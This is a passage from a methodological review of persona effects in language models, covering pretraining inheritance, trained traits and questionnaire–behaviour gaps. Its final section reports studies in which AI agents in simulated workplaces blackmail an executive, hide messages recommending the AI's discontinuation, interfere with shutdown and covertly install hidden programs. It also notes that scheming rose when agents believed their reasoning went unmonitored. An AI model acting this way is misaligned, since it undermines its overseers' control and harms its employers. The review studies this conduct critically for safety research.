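Although the changes differed, the persona effects largely carried over. A model's effects before training, multiplied by a single gain, predicted its effects after training with a Q² of 0.62 to 0.79. Some resemblance is inevitable, because any competent model will make a risk-taking character choose riskier options. To see how much of it was specific to the model, we can make the same prediction from other post-trained models' effects, which gave a median Q² of only 0.47. A model's own base therefore usually predicts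 its persona effects better than another company's post-trained model does.

The main exception also points to inheritance. Tülu 3's effects predicted those of the Llama 3.1 assistant with a Q² of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the assistant's own base model. The two assistants share that base and may also have learned similar things in post-training.

Measurements of the model's internal activations support the same conclusion. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied the same OLMo-3 base model in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They had it continue text about characters with a trait, such as cruelty, and characters with the opposite trait. They then subtracted the average activations for the second set from those for the first to get a *persona vector*. Adding the cruelty vector to the model's activations made its output more cruel. Usable vectors appeared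 within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked on the fully post-trained model. Their effect on evil and sycophantic behaviour weakened only during preference training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. Zhou and colleagues' results for OLMo-3 support this for preference training, but not for supervised fine-tuning, which changed the relative strength of different attributes. The vectors also show only that the finished model can still produce cruel text when someone alters its activations, not where its usual behaviour comes from. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, start from the view that post-training largely determines what a model will and won't do. The two views can both be right if pretraining teaches the model what a cruel character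 is like and post-training determines how readily that character appears.

A comparison of checkpoints before and after post-training cannot show what would have happened with different pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models on different data and then gave them all the same fine-tuning, so that any later differences could be attributed to pretraining. But a different fine-tuning mixture might strengthen or erase those differences.

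Stronger persona effects are not necessarily more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also compared the models with American survey data on 141 differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people. The base models got the direction of the difference right 54% to 70% of the time, and the post-trained models 57% to 70%. When the human respondents were split in half, the two halves agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Post-training significantly improved only Llama 3.1, so most of the models' mistakes about these groups probably existed before post-training.

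### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

A gain can't describe an effect that post-training creates. If a persona has no effect in the base model, x is 0, and the predicted effect after training is also 0 whatever the gain. The method is therefore better at finding inherited effects than new ones, and researchers should also report cases where x is near zero and y is not.

For Llama 3.1 and the three Qwen models, the comparison is between the base model and the finished assistant. It measures the combined effect of all the training stages between them, so it cannot show which stage caused a change. The models are also small, and larger ones may respond to personas differently.

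The prompt format is also a problem. Four completed examples help a base model do the task, but people don't normally talk to an assistant that way. When Zhou and colleagues gave the post-trained models their usual chat format instead, the improvement from separate gains in OLMo-3 was almost the same, at 3.13 points, but that comparison changes both the format and the training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted their prompts by describing a character called Alex in the third person, which changes the task from playing a character to predicting one.

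The answers were forced choices between A and B, and the log odds compare only the probabilities of those two letters. In one check with a reworded prompt, the post-trained Qwen2.5 assigned the two letters a combined probability as low as 0.2%, so the log odds compared two answers that the model would almost never give.

Zhou and colleagues also varied one attribute at a time. When they placed a single trait inside a full description of a person, its effect in the base models was 2% to 10% as large as when it appeared alone. We therefore can't predict a trait's effect in a detailed persona prompt from its effect when stated alone. In a smaller experiment, they crossed a country (the United States or India) with a preference that was relevant or irrelevant to the question. Training reduced the country's influence under relevant preferences, compared with irrelevant ones, in three pairs and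 increased it in one, while the change was unclear in two others.

### Traits trained into the weights

Researchers can also train a chosen trait into a model, which gives them a controlled version of what post-training does to the assistant persona. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into three small assistants. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in that character, and they trained the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained it on its descriptions of itself and on conversations between two copies of itself.

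To compare trained personas with prompted ones, researchers told the models to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models with a persona in the system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. On average, the trained models kept their personas best. The test is uneven because the new instruction contradicts the system prompt but doesn't contradict anything a trained model has been told. If training has made sarcasm a model's default, a sarcastic reply follows the instruction correctly. The result shows that training changed the assistant persona, but it doesn't show that a trained trait is stronger than a prompted one.

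In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more," and the trained model wrote the next reply. The trained model usually returned to its own character instead of copying the ordinary style of the first reply. A classifier that identified personas from the replies scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, where 1 is perfect.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) turns trained traits into adjustable factors. The researchers trained *low-rank adapters*, small sets of changes to a model's weights, to raise or lower five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If W₀ is the original weights and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes for two traits, the combined model has the weights

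W = W₀ + s₁ · ΔW₁ + s₂ · ΔW₂

The experimenter chooses the strengths s₁ and s₂. Setting one to zero removes its trait, and a negative value tends to reverse it. An experiment can therefore cross several strengths of two traits without training a new model for each combination.

In six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a stronger adapter generally produced more of its trait, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up. These results come mostly from another language model's scores. The adapters also affected other traits. The researchers trained a control adapter by the same procedure, with instructions not to change any of the five traits. It still changed how often the model apologised for mistakes it had not made, almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. The right baseline for a trained trait is therefore a model given the same training without the trait, because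 a comparison with the original model would mix the procedure's side effects with the effects of the trait.

The adapters also worked on blends of a base model and its assistant, even when the blend was only a quarter of the way from the base to the assistant. Closer to the base they seemed to fail, but the model may just have stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly, so it is unclear whether the traits need an assistant persona to act on.

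### A trained trait against an opposing prompt

The most direct comparison crosses a trained trait with a prompted one. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained four assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), two categories from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. They then prompted the trained models to show the opposite trait. The unmodified models, which they call "Base", had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't measure anything inherited from pretraining.

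In one task, the model chose between a machine with one observed payout and a machine with three. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine:

| Model | No personality prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified assistant | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained towards Feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |

Training lowered the rate by 43 percentage points without a prompt, but by only 12 with the Thinking prompt. In log odds, about a third of the training effect remained when the prompt was used. The prompt raised the rate by about 4 points in the unmodified assistant and 35 in the trained one. This interaction of about 31 points means we can't divide the trained model's behaviour into a fixed amount from training and a fixed amount from the prompt.

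Liu and colleagues made 138 such comparisons across tasks and models, and report that the trained tendency survived in 73.9% and reversed in 26.1%. Their definition of a reversal is misleading because they compare the trained model under the opposing prompt with the unmodified model without a prompt, so a large prompt effect can look like a reversal of the training effect.

This happened when Llama 3.2 3B chose between lotteries. Training towards Feeling raised its choice of the riskier lottery from 54.5% to 69.7%. Adding the Thinking prompt lowered the rate to 24.4% in the trained model and 22.9% in the unmodified model. Training therefore still raised the rate by 1.5 points under the prompt, so its effect almost disappeared but did not change direction. Liu and colleagues count this as a reversal because they compare 24.4% with 54.5%, the unmodified model's rate without the prompt.

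The full results show the same problem in most of the reversals. In at least 27 of the 36, the trained model still differed from the unmodified one in the original direction when both had the same prompt. The "retained" category is also unreliable. For at least 20 of its 102 tendencies, training had not changed the choice in the first place, often because the model chose the same option every time. The size of the training effect with and without the prompt is more informative than either count.

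The outcome also depends on what the researchers measure. On a personality questionnaire, the Feeling-trained Llama chose 82.6% Feeling answers without a prompt and 10.9% with the Thinking prompt. The unmodified model chose 8.7% with the same prompt. The prompt therefore removed almost all of the training's effect on the questionnaire answers, but some of the effect remained in the model's choice of machines.

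The comparison also depends on how strongly the researchers train the trait and how forcefully they word the prompt. Liu and colleagues used one training recipe and one fixed prompt for each trait, so their results can't show whether trained traits are generally harder to override than prompted ones. Researchers could use adapters with adjustable strength to test several levels of training against several strengths of prompt and find where one starts to outweigh the other.

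## Personality questionnaires compared with behaviour

A personality questionnaire is the quickest way to check whether a model has adopted a persona, but in the experiment with Thinking and Feeling, the same prompt affected a model's questionnaire answers and its choices differently. If such gaps are common, an experiment that records only questionnaire answers could be a poor guide to how a persona affects behaviour.

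### Agreeable answers without agreeable behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this with twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They wrote each persona from words that describe either agreeableness or self-regulation (the ability to control impulses and pursue goals). The models then rated statements about themselves from two standard questionnaires. The first, the Big Five Inventory, measures agreeableness and the other four traits from the adapter experiment, and the second measures self-regulation.

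The researchers also tested each persona on a task where psychologists would expect its trait to affect behaviour. For the agreeable persona, they gave the model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user who favoured the opposite answer, and recorded whether the model switched. For the self-regulated persona, they used a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. The model was told that good cards earned points and that a bad card would deduct points and end the game.

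Han and colleagues analysed the results in reverse, using the scores to predict whether the prompt contained the persona. A coefficient of β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β. In one comparison, β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness (multiplying the odds by about 52) and 0.03 for switching answers (multiplying them by 1.03). Across three ways of writing the persona, the coefficient for switching answers ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The card game gave no significant result with any of the three.

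The near-zero coefficients have other possible explanations. They pool twelve models, so a persona that made some models switch more and others less could appear to have no effect. The card game's instructions also told every model to maximise its points, so a model might work out the best number of cards whether its persona was patient or impulsive.

The earlier results on harmful questions and cheap flights showed that personas can change behaviour, but those personas were directly relevant to the choice. The link is less direct for a trait like agreeableness, since an agreeable person might or might not defer to a stranger about a moral dilemma.

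### Better questions and a shared conversation

Broad traits predict specific actions only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the gap might have come from the questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up 2 × 2 × 2 experiment on eleven models. The questions covered either the Big Five or the model's intentions and attitudes in the task itself, such as whether it intended to turn cards over carefully. The questionnaire and the task took place in either one conversation or two. The researchers varied either technical settings, such as temperature and the system prompt, or the persona, using 30 character descriptions.

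The Big Five predicted almost nothing in either arrangement. The table shows the correlations between the task-specific answers and behaviour:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

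The negative figures for bias mean that a model gave more stereotyped responses in the conditions where it reported a stronger intention to avoid them.

For sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was in a different conversation. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02), so having the questionnaire in the same conversation had evidently changed how they behaved. If an experimenter uses a questionnaire to check that a persona has worked and then runs the task in the same conversation, the questionnaire becomes a second treatment. Running the check in a separate call avoids this.

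Personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

Self-reports can predict behaviour poorly even when the questionnaire avoids human trait words. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model's answers were very consistent over 30 repetitions. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The raters agreed most about how guarded a model was, but the correlation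 with self-reports on that trait was −0.14. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models that figure is very uncertain. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports on questionnaire statements with their behaviour in scenarios derived from those statements, and also found that the self-reports were poor predictors.

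These two studies compare models rather than personas, so they are relevant to claims about training. Han and colleagues found that six post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than their base models did. Post-training may have changed the models' behaviour in the same direction, or it may have changed only how they describe themselves.

A factorial experiment whose only outcome is a questionnaire can still estimate a persona's AMCE accurately, but only for questionnaire answers. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers but had little effect on the labels that models gave to texts. Persona could therefore matter more than training for a model's survey answers but not for tasks such as labelling texts.

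### How much of the score comes from the questionnaire

A questionnaire score depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions, even when it is used only to measure what a model says. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave open-weight models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They asked the questions one at a time in a continuing conversation and repeated each questionnaire in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all sampling noise. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual questions on a five-point scale.

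Instability of 0.3 points mainly makes it harder to detect small effects and compare similar models. Suppose that a persona raises the answer to one question by 0.2 points. If we use one random order with the persona and another without it, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.3, or 0.42, which is too large to detect the effect. With twenty orders for each, the standard error falls to about 0.09. An effect of two points would be obvious in either case.

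Question order can affect answers only if the model sees its earlier answers, so asking each question in a new conversation removes this effect. The wording of the questions still matters. With reworded questions, keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in larger ones, although the study had only four of those. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation, even though many then gave higher probabilities to their chosen answers. Questions adapted to language models were no more stable than the originals. Models may also change their answers if they can tell they are being tested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that their self-descriptions then become more socially desirable.

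*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects with the effect of a persona on a common scale, which Tosato and colleagues did not do. The study tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It crossed five personas with five equivalent versions of each of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the persona, the instructions, the wording of the question, and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). Each questionnaire item therefore required 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts.

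The researchers read the probability of each answer directly and measured how far probability had to move along the scale to turn one distribution of answers into another. Moving all of it from 3 to 4 is a distance of 1. For the same persona and item, the distributions from two prompts with the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 on average, depending on the model. The instructions and answer symbols usually had more influence than the wording of the persona or the question. For most models and items, these four parts of the prompt, which shouldn't matter, together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. Personas explained more in the larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters they explained less than the other four parts on some items.

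This comparison is between four sources of unwanted variation and one persona factor, and its result depends on which personas are used. Schwager and colleagues took their personas from a general dataset and acknowledge that the descriptions may contain little about personality. Personas with sharply contrasting characters, such as a saint and a swindler, would have explained much more of the variation. The results show that a study with one set of instructions and one set of answer symbols can't distinguish a modest persona effect from an effect of those format choices, but they don't show that persona effects are small in general.

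### Moral susceptibility and moral robustness

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) separate two kinds of variation in questionnaire answers. They gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas.

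Let μ_pq be the average answer to item q under persona p, and σ_pq the standard deviation of the repeated answers. *Moral robustness* is

R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the average of σ_pq over all personas and items. For *moral susceptibility*, let τ_q be the standard deviation of μ_pq across the personas. Then

S = average of τ_q over the 30 items

If half the personas average 2 on an item and the other half average 4, τ_q is 1. Some of the results were:

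| Model | Robustness R | Average standard deviation σ̄ | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3, but personas changed the two models' answers by similar amounts. Robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated across all 15 models. A model can therefore give almost the same answer each time it plays one character and still answer very differently when it plays another.

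R is called "robustness", but it measures only how much the answers vary when the prompt stays exactly the same, at a temperature of 0.1. A model whose answers changed with small changes in the prompt's punctuation could still have a very high R. Because R is a reciprocal, it also magnifies differences between models that are already very consistent. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek amounts to 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

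Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly determines robustness and pretraining mainly determines susceptibility. They argue this because a model's family (Claude, GPT, Llama and so on) explains 96% of the variation in the logarithm of R, while susceptibility differs little between models and has no clear family pattern. But families differ in pretraining as well as post-training, and the study did not compare checkpoints. Family also explained 54% of the variation in susceptibility. Sorting the 15 models at random into six groups of the same sizes would explain 36% on average, so the study may have had too few models to detect a real pattern. The comparisons of models before and after post-training give more direct evidence, and in those comparisons post-training also changed the size of persona effects.

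### One persona and six cues

All these studies described their personas explicitly, but a prompt can signal an identity in other ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models. Some cues gave a name or stated the person's age, gender or ethnicity, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Others were earlier conversations, written by a real person from the relevant demographic group or generated by a language model. All the cues described the user and did not assign an identity to the model. The models answered questions about health, law, benefits, salaries, politics and personal conflicts, judged medical claims and wrote about political issues.

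Answers under different cues were highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96. We might expect the cues to be interchangeable, but they led to very different conclusions about bias. The researchers tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation written by a person | 9 of 24 |
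| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

The two results are compatible because most of the variation is between questions. Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor in 5% of cases for a mild symptom and 95% for a serious one. If one cue adds three percentage points for women and another subtracts three, the answers under the two cues will still be almost perfectly correlated, even though the gender effect has reversed. A similar reversal occurred with ethnicity. In judgements of personal conflicts and texts about politics, earlier conversations often produced lower scores for White users and higher ones for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite.

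Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement of an attribute as a request to take it into account. Someone who writes "I am 62" before asking about a headache presumably thinks their age matters. Real conversations are more natural but harder to interpret. The researchers used only five conversations per group and did not match them by topic, so a difference between groups might come from what those few people happened to discuss.

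The same problem probably affects assigned personas. "You are a retired nurse" and a paragraph of reminiscences about hospital wards may produce different characters. The experiment needs to include the cue that assigns the persona as a factor with several levels. If the persona effect has the same sign at every level, it is much more likely to come from the persona than from one way of assigning it.

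### Naming or disguising a famous experiment

Many of the questionnaires and tasks in this field are famous, so a model may have learned the expected results. Bose, whose version of the Asch conformity experiment was described earlier, designed a factorial experiment to address this problem. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. Bose crossed both factors with three persona conditions: none, agreeable and disagreeable.

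Four of the experiments gave these results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona:

| Experiment | Disguised, familiar | Disguised, invented | Named, familiar | Named, invented | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: follows a wrong majority | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% | 37% |
| Framing: extra preference for the sure option when outcomes are gains | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points | 50 points |
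| Anchoring: influence of a suggested number, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue after spending money | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 35 points |

Familiar content alone did not produce the famous conformity or framing effects. The model either did not identify the disguised experiments or identified them and answered normally. The effects depended on the name. Simple recall of a published result can't fully explain this, because the framing effect was larger with invented content. But that comparison used only one familiar and one invented scenario.

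Anchoring followed a different pattern. The suggested number did not affect the model's answer when the model could already answer correctly, but when the quantity was fictional, the model gave almost exactly the suggested number. Using that number may be sensible in the fictional case, since the prompt contained no other information about the quantity.

The prompt supplied the name, so the experiment does not show that the model recognised anything by itself. Some names also reveal the expected behaviour. Telling a model that it is taking part in a replication of the "Asch conformity experiment" more or less instructs it to conform. Bose suggests giving a task the wrong name to see whether the model follows the name or the task, but has not yet run that test.

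Adding a persona gave a clearer sign of recall in one model. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials, but in only 4% with the invented symbols. In gpt-oss-120B, switching to the symbols lowered the rate only from 97% to 86%. The Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even without a majority to follow, so the two tasks were not equally difficult for them. Apart from the conformity findings, all these results come from a single model and may not hold for others.

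In a fifth experiment, the model divided points between members of two arbitrary groups. When the prompt used the textbook groups and named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B refused in 24% of trials without a persona, but in about 2% with either the agreeable or the disagreeable persona. Having any identity may have led the model to treat the task more like fiction. A control persona with a name and no traits would help test this.

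### When the persona contains the answer

Bose described the agreeable persona as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly" and the disagreeable one as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". A conformity experiment measures whether the model disagrees with others, so a model that conforms less after reading the second description may simply be following an instruction. Bose therefore treats all the persona results as effects of these two descriptions rather than of agreeableness.

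The overlap between a persona and the behaviour being tested can be strong enough to ruin an experiment. In a test of reciprocity, another participant asked the model for a demanding favour, in some cases after doing the model a favour first. The agreeable persona always said yes and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the earlier favour. The persona determined the answer so strongly that the test could not show whether the earlier favour had any effect.

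Overlap does not easily explain all of the personas' effects. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the usual effect, from +62 points to −32 with familiar content. Yet neither persona mentions risk or gambling. A model told it is comfortable disagreeing might deliberately go against the expected result, but nobody has tested this.

The same concern applies to the contrast that Han and colleagues found. A persona written in words for agreeableness nearly states the answers to an agreeableness questionnaire, but gives much less guidance on whether to change one's mind over a moral dilemma. Part of the gap between self-report and behaviour could therefore arise because the persona's wording is closer to the questionnaire than to the task. To test this, an experimenter could also describe the same character through conduct in unrelated situations, such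 as cooking for a sick neighbour, and use both descriptions with both the questionnaire and the task. Bose has planned personas that describe behaviour instead of traits, but has not yet run that version.

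## Unsanctioned actions by AI agents in workplace scenarios

Questionnaires and card games can't show whether a persona would lead a model to do real damage, so researchers study *agents*, language models that can send emails, edit files and use other software. They put an agent in a simulated workplace and see whether it does something its employer would not want, such as blackmailing an executive or interfering with its own shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research to earlier claims that apes had learned language, and urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and use proper control conditions.

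*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a factorial experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers varied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

### Twelve factors in eleven workplaces

In this study, *unsanctioned behaviour* means a model acting on its own initiative in a way that violates norms or human intentions. Each workplace scenario gives the model one opportunity to do so. An assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI. A spam filter can discard a security alert, and an email assistant can fail to send a message its user asked for. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the relevant act.

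| Factor | What varies | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction (persona-like) | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | Strategic |
| Goal conflict | Whether the AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | Strategic |
| Threat to the AI | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none | Strategic |
| Action oversight | Whether people will review its actions | Strategic |
| Action efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its aim | Strategic |
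| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | Strategic |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | From encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned acts | Non-strategic |
| Independence instruction (persona-like) | From acting alone to having to consult people | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Non-strategic |
| Filler richness | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Non-strategic |
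| Date | When the scenario takes place | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning tag | The label the model puts around its reasoning | Non-strategic |

The two groups of factors are based on the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation. The strategic factors affect whether the unsanctioned act would make sense as a means to the AI's goals. The thesis implies no prediction about the other factors. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division as a judgement call.

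The factors closest to an assigned persona are a stated goal and an instruction to act independently. The AI's job never varies within a workplace. The security analyst role, for example, appears only in the scenarios about monitoring alerts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from that of the situation.

### Reading the logistic model

For model M in workplace E, the researchers assume that

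log odds of unsanctioned action = b(M, E) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The term b is a starting level for that model in that workplace. Each c adds the effect of one factor's value. If c for goal conflict is 0.69 higher with a conflict than without one, a conflict doubles the odds of unsanctioned action, since e^0.69 is about 2. This holds whatever the other eleven factors are. A rate of 5% would rise to 9.5%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

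A program drew each factor's value independently of the others, but some values were more likely than others. To see more unsanctioned behaviour, the researchers stated a goal in 89% of prompts and included a goal conflict in 75%.

The pooled analysis of several models estimated a separate b for each model in each workplace but a single set of effects for all of them. Some models contributed little to the estimates of those effects. GPT-5 took unsanctioned actions in only one of the 11 workplaces, and Claude Opus 4.5 in only two. If a model never misbehaves in a workplace, its runs there provide very little information about what would make it misbehave more often. The estimated effects then stay close to zero, where the Bayesian analysis starts.

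### Why they studied changes

A model's rate of misbehaviour in a single scenario is a poor guide to its character. In the best-known scenario (Lynch et al., 2025), an email agent learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) gave the same model a simplified version that allowed only one reply, and it acted coercively in only 2% of runs.

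Järviniemi and colleagues also argue for studying how a model's behaviour changes with its situation. A model that resists shutdown might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers might have found one of the many prompts that can push a model into almost any behaviour. Varying whether the model is under threat helps to distinguish these explanations, because the threat should matter only if the model tends to preserve itself.

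The same problem arises when a new model resists shutdown less often than an old one. It may care less about its survival, or it may be less willing to interfere with any procedure people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when a threat doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. An experimenter can tell them apart by comparing how often the model interferes when doing so would save it and when it would not.

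To know how much harm to expect, a developer still needs the absolute rate in situations like those where people will use the model.

### How tuning a scenario can create an effect

In the first versions of the workplace scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. They had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. This creates a risk of *circular analysis*, in which researchers choose a scenario because of its results and then treat those results as evidence about what caused the behaviour.

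Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which a model faces shutdown, and revises the scenario until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat, and the model misbehaves less often. Regression to the mean could produce this result even if threats have no effect in general. The researcher has selected a text that elicits misbehaviour unusually often with the threat in it, so almost any change would probably make misbehaviour less frequent.

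In an invented example, drafts of a scenario produce misbehaviour in 10% of runs on average, with or without a threat. A draft can exceed this average because its plot encourages misbehaviour regardless of the threat, or because its plot does so only in combination with the threat. If these two effects vary equally across drafts, a draft with a 30% rate when the threat is present gets about 10 of its 20 extra percentage points from each, so removing the threat would lower its rate to about 20%. Running both versions thousands more times would give about the same rates, because the difference comes from the text and not from chance variation between runs.

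To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, looking for changes that raised the average rate over all the combinations. Three quarters of those combinations included some kind of threat, so in the example, a draft whose average was 20 points above normal would still show a false effect of about 6 points. If only half had included a threat, the bias would have disappeared, because neither version would have had an advantage. The researchers acknowledge the problem but don't consider it a major limitation. Its size probably differs between workplaces, since some needed only a couple of modifications and others around a dozen.

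*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studied scheming, which means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. The researchers generated scenarios that gave the agent a long-term goal and a hint about pursuing it, ran four models on them, and kept the 400 in which at least one model had schemed. They then tested versions without the hint. In these versions, models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs with the goal and 22% to 32% without it.

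Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points, but the selection may have widened it. Some of the goals are also close to instructions to carry out the behaviour, as were some personas in the previous section. In one example, the agent's goal is to secure lasting access to its employer's systems so that it stays in use, which means that an agent that installs a hidden program is partly following instructions.

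The rate without a goal is also uncertain. The language model that judged the runs agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, but the published figures imply that it labelled every run in that check as scheming. The check therefore doesn't show that the model can recognise a run without scheming, and some of the runs counted in the 22% to 32% may be false positives.

### What changed the models' behaviour

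To compare the strategic and non-strategic factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group improved the model's fit to the data. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C the improvement from both. The strategic share is

(A + C − B) / 2C

This is a Shapley value, like the ones in Mohammadi's audits of the flight question. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the strategic factors contribute 60 when they come first and 50 when they come second. The average is 55, so their share is 55%.

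The actual share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. This doesn't mean that half of the models' misbehaviour is strategic. A factor can explain differences between runs only if it varies, and 89% of the prompts stated a goal. If only half had, this factor would have had about two and a half times as much variance, and so probably a larger share. The result also depends on how forcefully the researchers worded each factor.

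The individual effects are easier to interpret. The largest came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned actions, and instructions about independence, so both persona-like factors were among the top four. The researchers fitted the logistic model separately to each model in each workplace. Stated goals and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of the cases where they had a significant effect. The direction of the effect was less consistent for threats and reasoning privacy, and less consistent still for oversight. Ruan and colleagues even found that telling agents that people monitored their actions but not their reasoning raised scheming by about 5 points in three commercial models.

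Whether the act would work made little difference. Models that were calculating consequences should have been less willing to break a rule for no benefit. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. But the scenarios often spent several paragraphs on conflicts and threats, while the sign that the act would or wouldn't work could be as subtle as a calendar entry. The researchers did not systematically check whether the models had understood it. Asking the models in a separate call whether the act would succeed would help to show whether they had missed this information or disregarded it.

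Minor wording changes, such as rephrasing the user's request, had almost no effect. This is reassuring, given that blank lines could change the answer to the flight question.

Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether these differences arose in pretraining or post-training.

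### When asking a question counts as misbehaviour

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts. The effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models, mainly because of one workplace, where a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. The study counted this as unsanctioned because the email did not go out in time.

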